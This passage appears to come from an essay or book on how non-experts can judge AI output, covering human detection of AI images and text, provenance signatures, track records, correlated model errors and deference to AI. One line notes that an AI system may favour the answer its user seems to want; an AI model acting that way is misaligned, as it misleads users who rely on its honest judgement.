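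The method of teaching matters too. In a 2023 experiment, checklists of visual cues without pictures brought no significant improvement. When another team compared several kinds of lesson, pointing out artefacts in example images worked better than the others, including practice with feedback. This fits the chick study, in which novices improved quickly once somebody showed them where to look.

### Half an hour of training

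Kamali and colleagues tested 32 intelligence analysts from the United States government in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute talk and judged 40 more, which gave 2,544 usable judgements. The talk used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. It covered impossible anatomy, waxy textures, objects that could not work, inconsistent shadows and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The real images had flaws such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw does not prove an image is fake.

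Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72%. They attribute this mainly to real images, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points, while the 4-point gain on AI-generated images was not statistically significant. By this account, the analysts became less likely to mistake real photographs for AI-generated ones, whereas Chen's subjects became more likely to do so.

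But the published figures don't support this account. One group of analysts saw image set A before the talk and set B after it, and a second group saw them in the reverse order. The reported effect is how much more the second group improved than the first. Both groups attended the talk, so subtracting one improvement from the other cancels the effect of training and leaves mostly the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Isolating the effect of training requires comparing untrained and trained analysts on the same set, which can be done with the coefficients in the paper.

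| Images | Set A, untrained | Set A, trained | Set B, untrained | Set B, trained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 8 points |

So training seems to have raised accuracy by five or six points, mostly on AI-generated images. The paper's separate signal-detection analysis, which averages the two groups correctly, supports this. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance, and there was a small, insignificant shift towards saying "fake". Accuracy on real images did not fall, so the training still looks worthwhile, and better than a course that only makes people more suspicious. But the paper's most striking result, a gain of 39.8 points on portraits, comes from the same faulty subtraction and probably reflects easier portraits in one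 set.

After the talk, analysts also gave more specific reasons. Before it, they wrote things like "fingers" or "something looks off", and afterwards "chair seats don't levitate, usually". The change suggests the talk helped them describe what they saw, though only 24 left comments.

Their work as analysts had given them no advantage at the start. They began at about the level of the general public, who had scored 72% on real images and 76% on AI-generated ones in an earlier study with a larger pool of the same pictures. In *AI Images vs. Real Photographs*, Osińska, Kortas and colleagues (2025) found that experience with AI graphics helped viewers recognise real photographs but not AI images, though their sample of 36 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

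The images came from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and the faces in Chen's study came from an even older technique. Nobody has shown that the training works on current generators, or that its effect lasts beyond the session. Even if it does, most images people see are real, so false alarms could outnumber correct detections. Suppose 10 images in 1,000 are fake. Trained analysts with the average rates in the table would catch about 9 of them, but would also flag about 327 of the 990 real ones. Fewer than 3% of the images they flagged would be fake.

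### Specialists looking at their own field

Specialists might do better with pictures from their own field. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, showed such pictures to 24 researchers, all active peer reviewers with doctorates and more than five years' experience. Half of the 104 images came from published papers, and half were versions AI had altered to change the result. Some showed western blots, in which proteins appear as dark bands, and the rest showed tumours from animal experiments.

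The researchers were right 50.5% of the time. They called 38.5% of both the altered and the genuine images fake, so their d′ was zero. Approval from one of them would have been useless to an editor, because they passed 61.5% of the images in each group. Individual researchers varied a great deal in how often they said "fake", but much less in how often they were right.

Luo and colleagues gave the readers no training and tested only two kinds of image. They also left out alterations that had failed, so the result doesn't measure how often forgeries succeed. But it shows that being able to interpret a western blot is different from being able to tell whether it is genuine. The best of three commercial detectors did better than the readers, but not well enough to rely on. Given one altered and one genuine image, it would have rated the altered one as more suspicious about 79% of the time.

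Specialists may do worse than beginners at spotting AI-generated images, according to a small study of 31 dermatologists. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed them four pictures of vitiligo, a disease that leaves pale patches on the skin. AI had generated one of the pictures. Eight of nine trainees identified it, but only eight of 22 experienced dermatologists and none of the three leading vitiligo specialists did.

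Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the specialists recognised the disease so quickly that they never examined the picture. But the paper's accuracy figures imply that the three leading specialists called real photographs fake six times out of nine, compared with 12 times out of 27 for the trainees, so the specialists were clearly suspicious, but of the wrong pictures. The test used only one AI image and three real photographs from the internet, and the real ones may just have looked strange to them. The groups were tiny, and the experienced dermatologists were also older, so age or familiarity with digital images might explain the difference.

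Once they knew which picture was fake, all three specialists named a biological fault in it. The man's eyebrows and beard had kept their colour where the skin beneath had turned pale, although vitiligo typically whitens hair as well. No trainee mentioned this. The specialists had the knowledge but had not used it, perhaps because dermatologists get feedback only from real patients. Shapiro and colleagues note that radiologists likewise often do no better than guessing at recognising synthetic chest X-rays.

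### Do frequent chatbot users recognise AI text?

With text, too, expertise in the subject seems to help little. In *Confidence without consensus?*, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026) gave eight urologists 60 abstracts, 15 from published papers and 45 generated by AI models in April 2026. The urologists recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They were no more accurate when they felt confident, and they agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) describes similar difficulties among psychotherapists judging psychological advice and coaches judging training plans. University lecturers in one of the studies it covers did slightly better, recognising 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

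People who often write with chatbots may be better at recognising AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked readers to judge English articles of up to 1,000 words. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than guessing. Five who often used them for editing, copywriting and similar work identified about 93% of AI articles in the first round and mislabelled about 3% of human ones as AI. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. They had received no training, but they had seen a great deal of text at work that they knew came from a chatbot.

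Two larger studies found no clear benefit from frequent use. It did not predict accuracy among the Czech readers. Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination*, analysed the answers of 390 Japanese readers and found that how often they used chatbots for writing made no clear difference. These readers recognised 43.7% of AI texts. Random clicking would have scored 43%, because only three of the seven points on the answer scale counted as correct.

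The studies differ in ways that may explain this. Russell and colleagues found one outstanding reader and then recruited four others with a similar background, so the five show what some people can do, not how frequent users usually perform. The articles they read were also much longer than the Czech passages, which gave them more chances to notice something. Editing chatbot prose for a living probably teaches more than asking a chatbot for a daily email. The summary of research in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) also treats daily users as an exception, but it relies on the same five readers. All three experiments used models from 2024, so they don't show how well frequent users recognise text from current models.

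AI models now recognise AI text better than almost any person. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of fully AI-written texts and misclassified one human text in 9,687 as AI-written. The d′ values in the table below are approximate because they come from group averages.

| Who judged | Material | AI work called AI | Genuine work called AI | d′ |
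|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts before training (Kamali and colleagues) | Photographs and AI images | 78% | 36% | 1.1 |
| Analysts after training | Photographs and AI images | 86% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Biomedical researchers (Luo and colleagues) | Scientific images | 38.5% | 38.5% | 0 |
| Urologists (Hack and colleagues) | Abstracts | 49% | 38% | 0.3 |
| Lecturers (*Is it Cake or is it AI?*) | Academic texts | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
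| Four people who rarely or never write with chatbots (Russell and colleagues) | Articles | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Five people who often do | Articles | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | Mixed texts | 97% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

### Origin is not truth

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not help the ecologist, who already knows that an AI system wrote her forty pages on seagrass. An artefact can show where a text came from, or that the process behind it malfunctioned, but it is not a reliable guide to whether a claim is true. If a chemist who writes poor English asks a chatbot to polish an accurate paper, the result will be full of phrases typical of chatbots. A false claim may have no artefacts, since a wrong constant for sulphide looks the same as the right one.

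Suppose 800 of 1,000 papers are right, and AI wrote half of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. An editor who detects and rejects every AI-written paper keeps 400 right papers and 100 wrong ones, so the share that is right stays at 80%. Rejecting AI-written papers raises that share only if AI writing is more common among wrong papers than among right ones, which may vary by field or year.

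Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, ask readers about origin and truth separately, and point out that a machine's paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. They conclude that people cannot recognise machine-written news, but their evidence is thin, because only about 2% of their texts were human-written, which leaves fewer than 50 judgements for comparison. The distinction between origin and truth is still sound, and *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) shows that it is useful. Readers in that study answered both questions about AI-written texts. They recognised 44.6% of the true texts and 58.6% of the false ones as AI-written. If they had believed only the texts that seemed human to them, they would have accepted 55% of the true texts and 41% of the false ones. When they judged truth directly, they accepted 66% of the true texts and 25% of the false ones. Asking whether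 the story was true worked much better than asking who wrote it, at least with news, about which most readers know something.

Origin matters more when an image serves as a record. A western blot is evidence only because a laboratory ran the experiment, so a generated one is worthless as evidence even if the protein behaves as it shows. The same goes for a photograph of a healthy meadow in high-sulphide mud. But exposing a fake doesn't settle whether what it shows is true. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains, and 32 services ran late. A sharp-eyed viewer might have spotted the fake, but the earthquake might still have damaged the bridge, so somebody had to go and inspect it.

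Artefacts of malfunction are more useful to the ecologist. If she saw garbled labels on a graph, a paragraph that stops halfway or a reference to a figure that doesn't exist, she would know that something had gone wrong and could look harder at that part of the analysis. She can't assume that a report without such artefacts is sound, because a system can misjudge the dredging rules without producing any, and readers tend to trust fluent prose more than they should. Nor could she easily train herself to see errors in cross-field reports. She would need many reports with known errors and somebody to tell her promptly whether she was right, but the truth about dead seagrass may take years to emerge. Reports with planted errors could give her only some of that practice.

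### Why cues expire

A person who learns to recognise fakes learns the patterns of particular generators, and developers have reason to remove the patterns that people notice. One of the five expert readers in the study by Russell and colleagues caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles, and 93% after an extra round of paraphrasing, but only 17% of articles by the newer model o1-pro. This reader treated contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them freely. When o1-pro also had instructions to avoid typical AI phrasing, the reader caught none. Another reader, who relied on a list of overused words, did worse on articles by Claude because Claude overused different ones.

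The majority vote stayed accurate through these changes because the other readers relied on different cues, such as quotations that all sounded alike. A group that uses varied cues therefore loses its skill more slowly than one person who relies on a favourite cue. But a person whose cue no longer works gets no warning, and may feel as sure as before.

Models released at the same time also differ in how easily readers recognise their texts. The Japanese readers recognised 56% of the texts by Claude 3.5 but only 25% of those by ChatGPT's o1. The urologists found a later Claude model the hardest to recognise, at 40%, and GPT-5.5 the easiest, at 57%. GPT-5.5 had put about twice as many numbers into its abstracts as the human authors or the other models, which may have made them easier to recognise. A single software update could make this cue useless to a urologist who had learned it.

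AI-written text still has detectable traces of style. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that a simple statistical classifier using only features of style could separate human from AI-written text more than 90% of the time, though only 79% of the time for one generator, GPT-OSS 120B. Text that AI has merely edited has no such consistent footprint. AI models have become better at detecting AI text as they have become better at writing it. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge both who had written a text and who had thought of its ideas. GPT-4o, from 2024, got both right for 27% of documents, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 91%. Software can keep up with better generators while a person with a half-hour course cannot, but only in judging where a text came from.

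### Provenance and the subject itself

Loth and colleagues argue for attaching a verifiable history to content when someone creates it, instead of asking people to detect fakes afterwards. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program can calculate a short fingerprint of a file and sign it with a secret key. If anyone later changes the file without signing it again, the fingerprint no longer matches. This check does not depend on how realistic fakes are, and software can do it for a viewer with no training.

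A valid signature shows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the caption is true or that the photographer didn't stage the scene. A missing signature proves little, since older cameras don't sign their pictures and many websites strip the information out. Provenance is most useful where somebody can require it. Luo and colleagues want journals to demand the original, uncropped images and examine the data that cameras store with them. The ecologist could ask for the original files of any photographs in her analysis and compare their dates and positions with the survey boat's log.

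Luo and colleagues also want reviewers to look less for digital artefacts and more for faults in the biology, such as a protein band at the wrong molecular weight or a tumour that grows impossibly fast. Unlike a waxy texture, such faults count against the claim no matter who or what made the image. They also don't go out of date when a company releases a new generator, although better generators will presumably make fewer of them. Numerical consistency tests have the same advantages.

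The dermatologists' experience shows that people have to look for such faults on purpose. The three leading specialists missed the coloured eyebrows until they learned that the picture was fake. AI models may help with the search. When Shapiro and colleagues told three models that the picture was synthetic, two found all five biological faults the researchers had listed, and the third found four. But nobody tested whether the models or the specialists would also find faults in a real photograph if told it was fake. Real patients don't always match the textbook, and a viewer who has just heard that something is wrong may treat any oddity as proof.

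Looking for faults in the subject matter also brings back the need for a specialist. The ecologist would notice a photograph of seagrass thriving at a depth where it gets no light, but she would miss an equally impossible graph of sulphide in the mud.

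## Judging a source by its record and by agreement

Suppose the ecologist gives her surveys to a second AI system, made by another company, and it attributes the dieback to two hot summers instead of the dredging rules. Both analyses read well, and she can't judge the chemistry in either. She can still look for evidence of how reliable each system is.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the problem of a novice facing two rival experts. He was answering Hardwig, whose account seemed to make a layman's trust blind. Goldman argued that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's case is better than the other's. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use:

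- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Goldman had human experts in mind, and most of this evidence changes in value when the source is an AI system.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

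A novice can check some of an expert's premises. The ecologist, for example, knows which bays had dredgers. But most of the premises require expertise the novice lacks, so Goldman also suggested watching how the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. He warned that speed and polish are weak signs of expertise, since well-coached witnesses have them too. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. Grundmann, in an essay also called *Experts*, doubts that debating skill deserves any substantial weight.

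A rebuttal deserves even less weight when it comes from an AI system. The ecologist can ask either system to defend the other's conclusion, and it will do so within seconds, in the same confident prose. If a system can rebut the right answer as easily as the wrong one, its rebuttal is barely evidence of which answer is right. Researchers have tried to make arguments more informative by having AI systems debate before a judge.

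Goldman sees credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners themselves accept. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are exam results and benchmark scores. But someone who passes a chemistry exam usually has other abilities that the exam didn't test, such as noticing that a sample has the wrong label, and an AI system with the same mark may lack them. Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. An AI product can change much faster, since its developer can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the product's name.

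Grundmann recommends first checking whether human experts belong to the scientific community, which selects people through training, competition and criticism, and then following the consensus among its members. No AI system has been through that selection, although scientists who test one can vouch for what they tested.

Interests can bias a source's conclusions even when no one lies. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI system has no salary or career to protect, which Lange counts as a possible advantage. But its developer has a product to sell, and the system may favour the answer its user seems to want.

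The ecologist can test for that kind of leaning more easily in the system than in a human witness. She can open several fresh conversations and word the question to favour dredging in some, heat in others and neither in the rest. If the conclusion changes to match the wording, it is weak evidence. If it stays the same, the system may still have a bias learned from the scientific literature. Goldman thought that biases shared by a whole field were especially hard for a novice to detect, and a second system trained on the same papers may well share them.

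### Reading a track record

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't check answers she doesn't understand, but some answers become easy to check later. It takes an astronomer to predict an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner may not know what is wrong with it, but she can tell whether a repair worked. When there are thousands of possible repairs, someone who keeps choosing the right one is unlikely to be guessing.

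Levy accepts that people use all of Goldman's criteria, but argues that using them thoroughly enough to settle a real dispute takes expertise that novices lack. Working brakes show that a mechanic can fit new pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Economists and epidemiologists still disagree about whether lockdowns did more good than harm, so a novice can hardly score their predictions. Levy says that when a record is plain to everyone, people have usually used it already and the dispute has ended. He compares a novice who picks a winner to a scientist who passes judgement on a field outside her own. He thinks the criteria only help people extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its graduates, so they can't help someone who trusts the wrong institutions to begin with.

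Levy's argument is strong for long-running disputes such as the one over climate change, where organised groups work to obscure the record. It is weaker for AI systems, which are so new that people have had little time to use their records. Levy wants institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise, as trade associations and stock exchanges once did for honest traders. Forecasting contests already do something like this. Entrants state probabilities before the events, and the organisers score them afterwards. Under one common rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Anyone can redo the arithmetic, and the outcomes are usually public.

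In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Someone who knows no economics or politics can conclude from that result that these systems probably forecast well.

"Probably" is needed because luck affects short records. Suppose one forecaster gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, another gets 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The worse forecaster will be ahead about 18% of the time after 20 questions, but only about 1% of the time after 200. Luck also contributes more to the winner's score when many people enter, so the Cup winners' results in their next contest will be a better measure of their skill.

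In *Track Records*, Huang used a computer model to show that even complete and accurate records can mislead a community. Simulated scientists estimated how often a coin lands heads. Each one tossed the coin, updated her estimate with more or less skill and predicted the next toss. Everyone could see everyone else's average score. When the scientists worked alone, those with the best records soon tended to have the most accurate beliefs. When they also moved their estimates towards those of the top scorers, the whole group became less accurate, and being widely consulted became a much poorer sign of being right.

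The trouble began when the other scientists copied early leaders who had been lucky, before the luck evened out. Everyone's estimates then became so similar that scores could hardly separate them. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who says 70% has only a little more than an even chance of outscoring someone who says 72% over 100 tosses. Raising that chance to 98% would take more than 8,000 tosses. Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait 50 tosses before consulting the records. Having half of them choose their informants at random helped less.

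The ecologist is better placed than Huang's scientists, because she can read a record without influencing it. She should still prefer a long record to a short one. She should also check whether the forecasters could see one another's forecasts, because a forecaster who copies the leader will have nearly as good a record.

### When a record carries over

A source's record in one kind of task is sometimes evidence of how well it will do another. Huang suggests that success in making electric cars might count in favour of a company that plans to make electric helicopters, but offers no general rule. Levy points out that judging whether a skill transfers can itself take expertise.

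A source's record on one task justifies trusting it on another only if the first task would have exposed the mistakes that matter in the second. Questions in forecasting contests have definite answers that arrive by a known date. The seagrass question is about what would have happened under the old dredging rules, so no outcome will ever settle it. A system could win every forecasting contest and still use the wrong constant for sulphide, because the contests would not penalise that error.

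Measured performance can drop sharply between tasks that look alike. Kosmos, for example, was much less reliable at synthesis than at data analysis. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained a detector to pick out false claims that two AI models had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it rated the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on the kinds of material it was trained on. On new kinds of material, this fell to 64–66%, where guessing would give 50%.

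The most useful record for the ecologist would therefore show how well the system has explained seagrass diebacks whose causes were later established. If nobody has compiled one, she could test the system on a few cases herself. For a meadow that died after an oil spill, for example, she could leave out the spill but include measurements from which a good analyst could infer it. Unpublished cases would be best, because the system's training data may include published ones.

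### When agreement counts

She could also ask a third AI system and go with the majority. Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

The majority is right 89.6% of the time, and when all three agree, they are right about 98.5% of the time. But if the three always make the same errors, they always agree, and both figures are 80%.

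Goldman made the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Asking the followers adds nothing, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Let X and Y be two people who believe some claim H. Their joint belief multiplies the odds of H by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

Here P(X | H) is the probability that X believes H if H is true, and P(Y | X, H) is the probability that Y believes H if H is true and X believes it. If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence, even if Y agrees with X only 40% of the time. Y's agreement adds evidence if Y might have noticed a mistake that X missed, either by running a separate experiment or by examining X's reasons critically.

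Grundmann thinks that scientists usually meet this condition, which is why he rates their consensus so highly. Levy replies that scientists constantly and properly rely on one another, and that only someone who knows a field well can tell when they do so too much. Researchers can avoid this difficulty with AI models by asking many of them questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistakes.

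Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several of the 15 models it tested got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not show which one.

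A standard formula converts such overlap into an effective number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had a correlation of 0.39 and were therefore worth 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding judges would hardly help, since even a hundred with the same correlation would be worth only about two and a half.

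Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figure comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

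### Using a second model well

Choosing a second model from a different developer can reduce shared errors but may not eliminate them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, were more likely to agree when both were wrong. It also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

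Gorbett, Shaham and Jana measured how much a different family of models helps. They studied how often two models both accept a false claim, so that nobody gets a warning. If each model accepts a share p of false claims, both accept a share of

$$p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p).$$

The table shows the result when each model accepts 20% of false claims.

| Correlation between the models' errors | False claims that both accept |
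|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

The two middle values in the table come from Gorbett and colleagues, who read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it was slightly higher. Accuracy matters more than family. If both models in the table accepted only 10% of false claims, they would both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time, even with a correlation of 0.36. The ecologist should therefore choose the most accurate second system she can find, and treat a different developer as a smaller advantage.

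She can also catch some shared errors without knowing any chemistry. She asks a system in one conversation whether a change in the mud raises sulphide, and in another whether the same change lowers sulphide. If both answers are yes, at least one is wrong. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models had both accepted in their written answers. In the remaining cases, the models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

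Asking the same model repeatedly is a poor substitute for consulting a second source. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed an exercise in which 53 students put difficult science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions. Those answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% for its most frequent answers across all questions, so its consistency was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Consistency was somewhat better evidence for one of the smaller models. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a newer model that has learned a misconception can also repeat it every time.

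Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two systems give incompatible answers, at least one is wrong, and the ecologist knows which answers to check. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) used one small model to calculate how improbable the words in another model's answer were. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the answering model's own uncertainty. It failed when the two models had the same gaps in their knowledge. In one pairing on trivia questions, it did worse than guessing.

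The ecologist can't measure that signal in an ordinary chat window, but she can ask the second system the same question and compare the answers. When Gorbett and Jana tested this simpler method on pairs of systems with unequal ability, it did at least as well as the signal on all four sets of questions. On school mathematics, it ranked wrong answers as more suspect than right ones about 90% of the time. The second system should not see the first one's answer, because it might follow that answer. If the two disagree about sulphide, she can take that specific question to a chemist.

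### Fifteen experts, fewer than two opinions

People can also agree without being right. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and counts how many buy something from each. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of such tests to look at 50 pairs of pages and say which had won. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they felt confident. Their majority verdict was right on 24 of the 50 pairs.

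Yet they agreed with one another far more than expected by chance. Their votes had a correlation of 0.54, so by the formula above the 15 were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. Dooskin attributes the agreement to a shared folk wisdom about what makes a good page. AI judges had the same weakness. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of judges that differed in model or instructions scored 0.74 and 0.88 with each other but only about 0.2 with the real outcomes.

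This is a company's paper about its own product, and it labels the result for the human experts as exploratory. Fifty pairs are too few to rule out a true accuracy of about 58%. The selection of tests also matters, because the original page won in half of the 50 pairs but in only about a fifth of the clear results in the catalogue they came from. Practitioners who share the designers' taste would tend to prefer the new version, so they would look skilled on the full catalogue but no better than chance on these 50 pairs. They might therefore do better in everyday work, but mainly because new versions win most of the tests that end up in such catalogues.

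Someone who had polled these 15 people about a new page would have found a fairly clear consensus but learned almost nothing from it. Agreement adds evidence only if the people who agree are individually better than chance, and the way to find out is to check their record on similar questions.

### Deferring to an AI system or weighing its answer

Suppose the system has a good record and is more reliable than the ecologist on some question. Preemptionists think she should accept its answer outright, while Lange thinks she should weigh it with her own reasons. Grundmann, who defends outright deference to human experts, argues that a layperson should set her own reasons aside. Recognising someone as an expert undermines those reasons, because the expert has considered more of the evidence and reasons from it better.

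Lange sees particular dangers in treating AI systems this way. A good record may lead users to assume that the system has taken their reasons into account when it hasn't. If the system returns only a verdict, a user who has set aside her own reasons is left with none. Specialists who always defer may also lose the skills they need to notice when the system fails.

Suppose the system is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the ecologist is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The system and the ecologist agree on 66% of questions, and their shared answer is right in about 95% of those cases. When they disagree, the system is right 79% of the time. She should therefore adopt its answer every time, as Grundmann would advise. The two sides differ because weighing her own view also shows her which answers most need another check.

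If the system has already accounted for everything the ecologist knows, her disagreement adds no information and Grundmann is right. If she knows something it left out, such as the stormy year when volunteers missed half a meadow, Lange's approach is better, and she may be more reliable than the system on questions about her own surveys. Lange suggests that users can give the system their reasons and ask it to reassess. If the ecologist mentions the storm and the system revises its conclusion about those two bays, it had not allowed for the storm before. If the conclusion stays the same, she can ask where the analysis corrected for the missing seagrass and check that step herself.

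Both philosophers support deferring to a source only if it has been shown to be reliable. Grundmann asks the layperson to identify the expert first. Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems would easily meet his standard, and that narrow, clinically tested programs for reading medical images were among the closest. Neither view requires the ecologist to accept a dredging verdict outright from a system that nobody has tested on dead seagrass.

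## How much a checker needs to know

The ecologist will probably have questions that only a chemist can answer, whichever AI system she trusts more. She could learn the chemistry and the economics herself, but that would take years, and the next analysis might depend on genetics.

The checker doesn't need to know every discipline well. If the analysis came with a certificate, as a Lean proof does, she would hardly need to know any of them. Without one, she has to know enough to question the people who understand each part.

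### Talking physics without doing it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as running an experiment that other specialists would accept. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently with a field's practitioners without being able to do their work. People acquire it mainly by talking with practitioners over a long time. Collins and Evans also describe three lower levels, which people can reach by reading.

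| Level | What the ecologist could do with sediment chemistry |
|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | Repeat that sulphide is poisonous to seagrass |
| Popular understanding | Explain roughly how bacteria in airless mud produce it |
| Primary source knowledge | Read the papers and look up the constants |
| Interactional expertise | Discuss with chemists which measurements they trust, and why |
| Contributory expertise | Take the cores and do the analysis herself |

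Much of what specialists think of one another's work is never published, so a checker can't get from the third level to the fourth by reading more. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection, co-wrote a journal article linking gravitational waves to bursts of gamma rays. Other physicists in the field ignored the article because they had long since stopped believing his detections. An outsider who found it in a library could not have known this. An AI system that learned a field from its publications may have the same difficulty.

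Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, but he couldn't do their calculations. In a test reported in 2006, a physicist set seven questions about the field that could be answered without mathematics. Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers, and nine other researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist's. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins's.

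None of the nine identified him, but even if 28% of such researchers could have picked him out, a panel of nine would still have failed to do so about one time in twenty. The test also involved only one sociologist, Collins, who had spent more than thirty years with the physicists. He passed a more elaborate version in 2016, with eight questions and a comparison with physicists from other fields, but that version also tested only him.

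Both tests measured how well he answered questions, not how well he found mistakes. Someone can talk sensibly about noise in a detector and still overlook a wrong sign in an analysis of it. Nobody has used these tests to estimate how often a checker with interactional expertise misses mistakes.

Such a person can still be useful. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists in the United States learned the language of clinical trials well enough to argue with the researchers running them. They objected, for example, to excluding patients who took other medicines, since many patients would take them anyway. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how researchers came to accept some of the activists' arguments. The activists couldn't have run a laboratory, but they knew something about patients that the researchers had overlooked, and they had learned to express it in terms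 relevant to trial design.

The ecologist could do something similar with a few weeks of reading and long conversations with a chemist. She might learn to ask whether constants measured in cold northern mud hold in her warmer bays. She would also learn that she needs a sediment geochemist, because a chemist who works on plastics may know little more about mud than she does. She still couldn't tell whether the geochemist's answer was right, and if two geochemists disagreed, she could choose between them only by evidence such as their track records.

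### Standards that outsiders cannot see

The philosopher Elijah Millgram is much more pessimistic. In *The Great Endarkenment* (2015), he argues that Enlightenment thinkers told people to think for themselves, and that people who did so produced so much knowledge that they had to specialise. Each field then developed its own standards for good arguments and results, which outsiders don't understand well enough to apply or assess. Specialists therefore depend on conclusions from other fields that they cannot evaluate.

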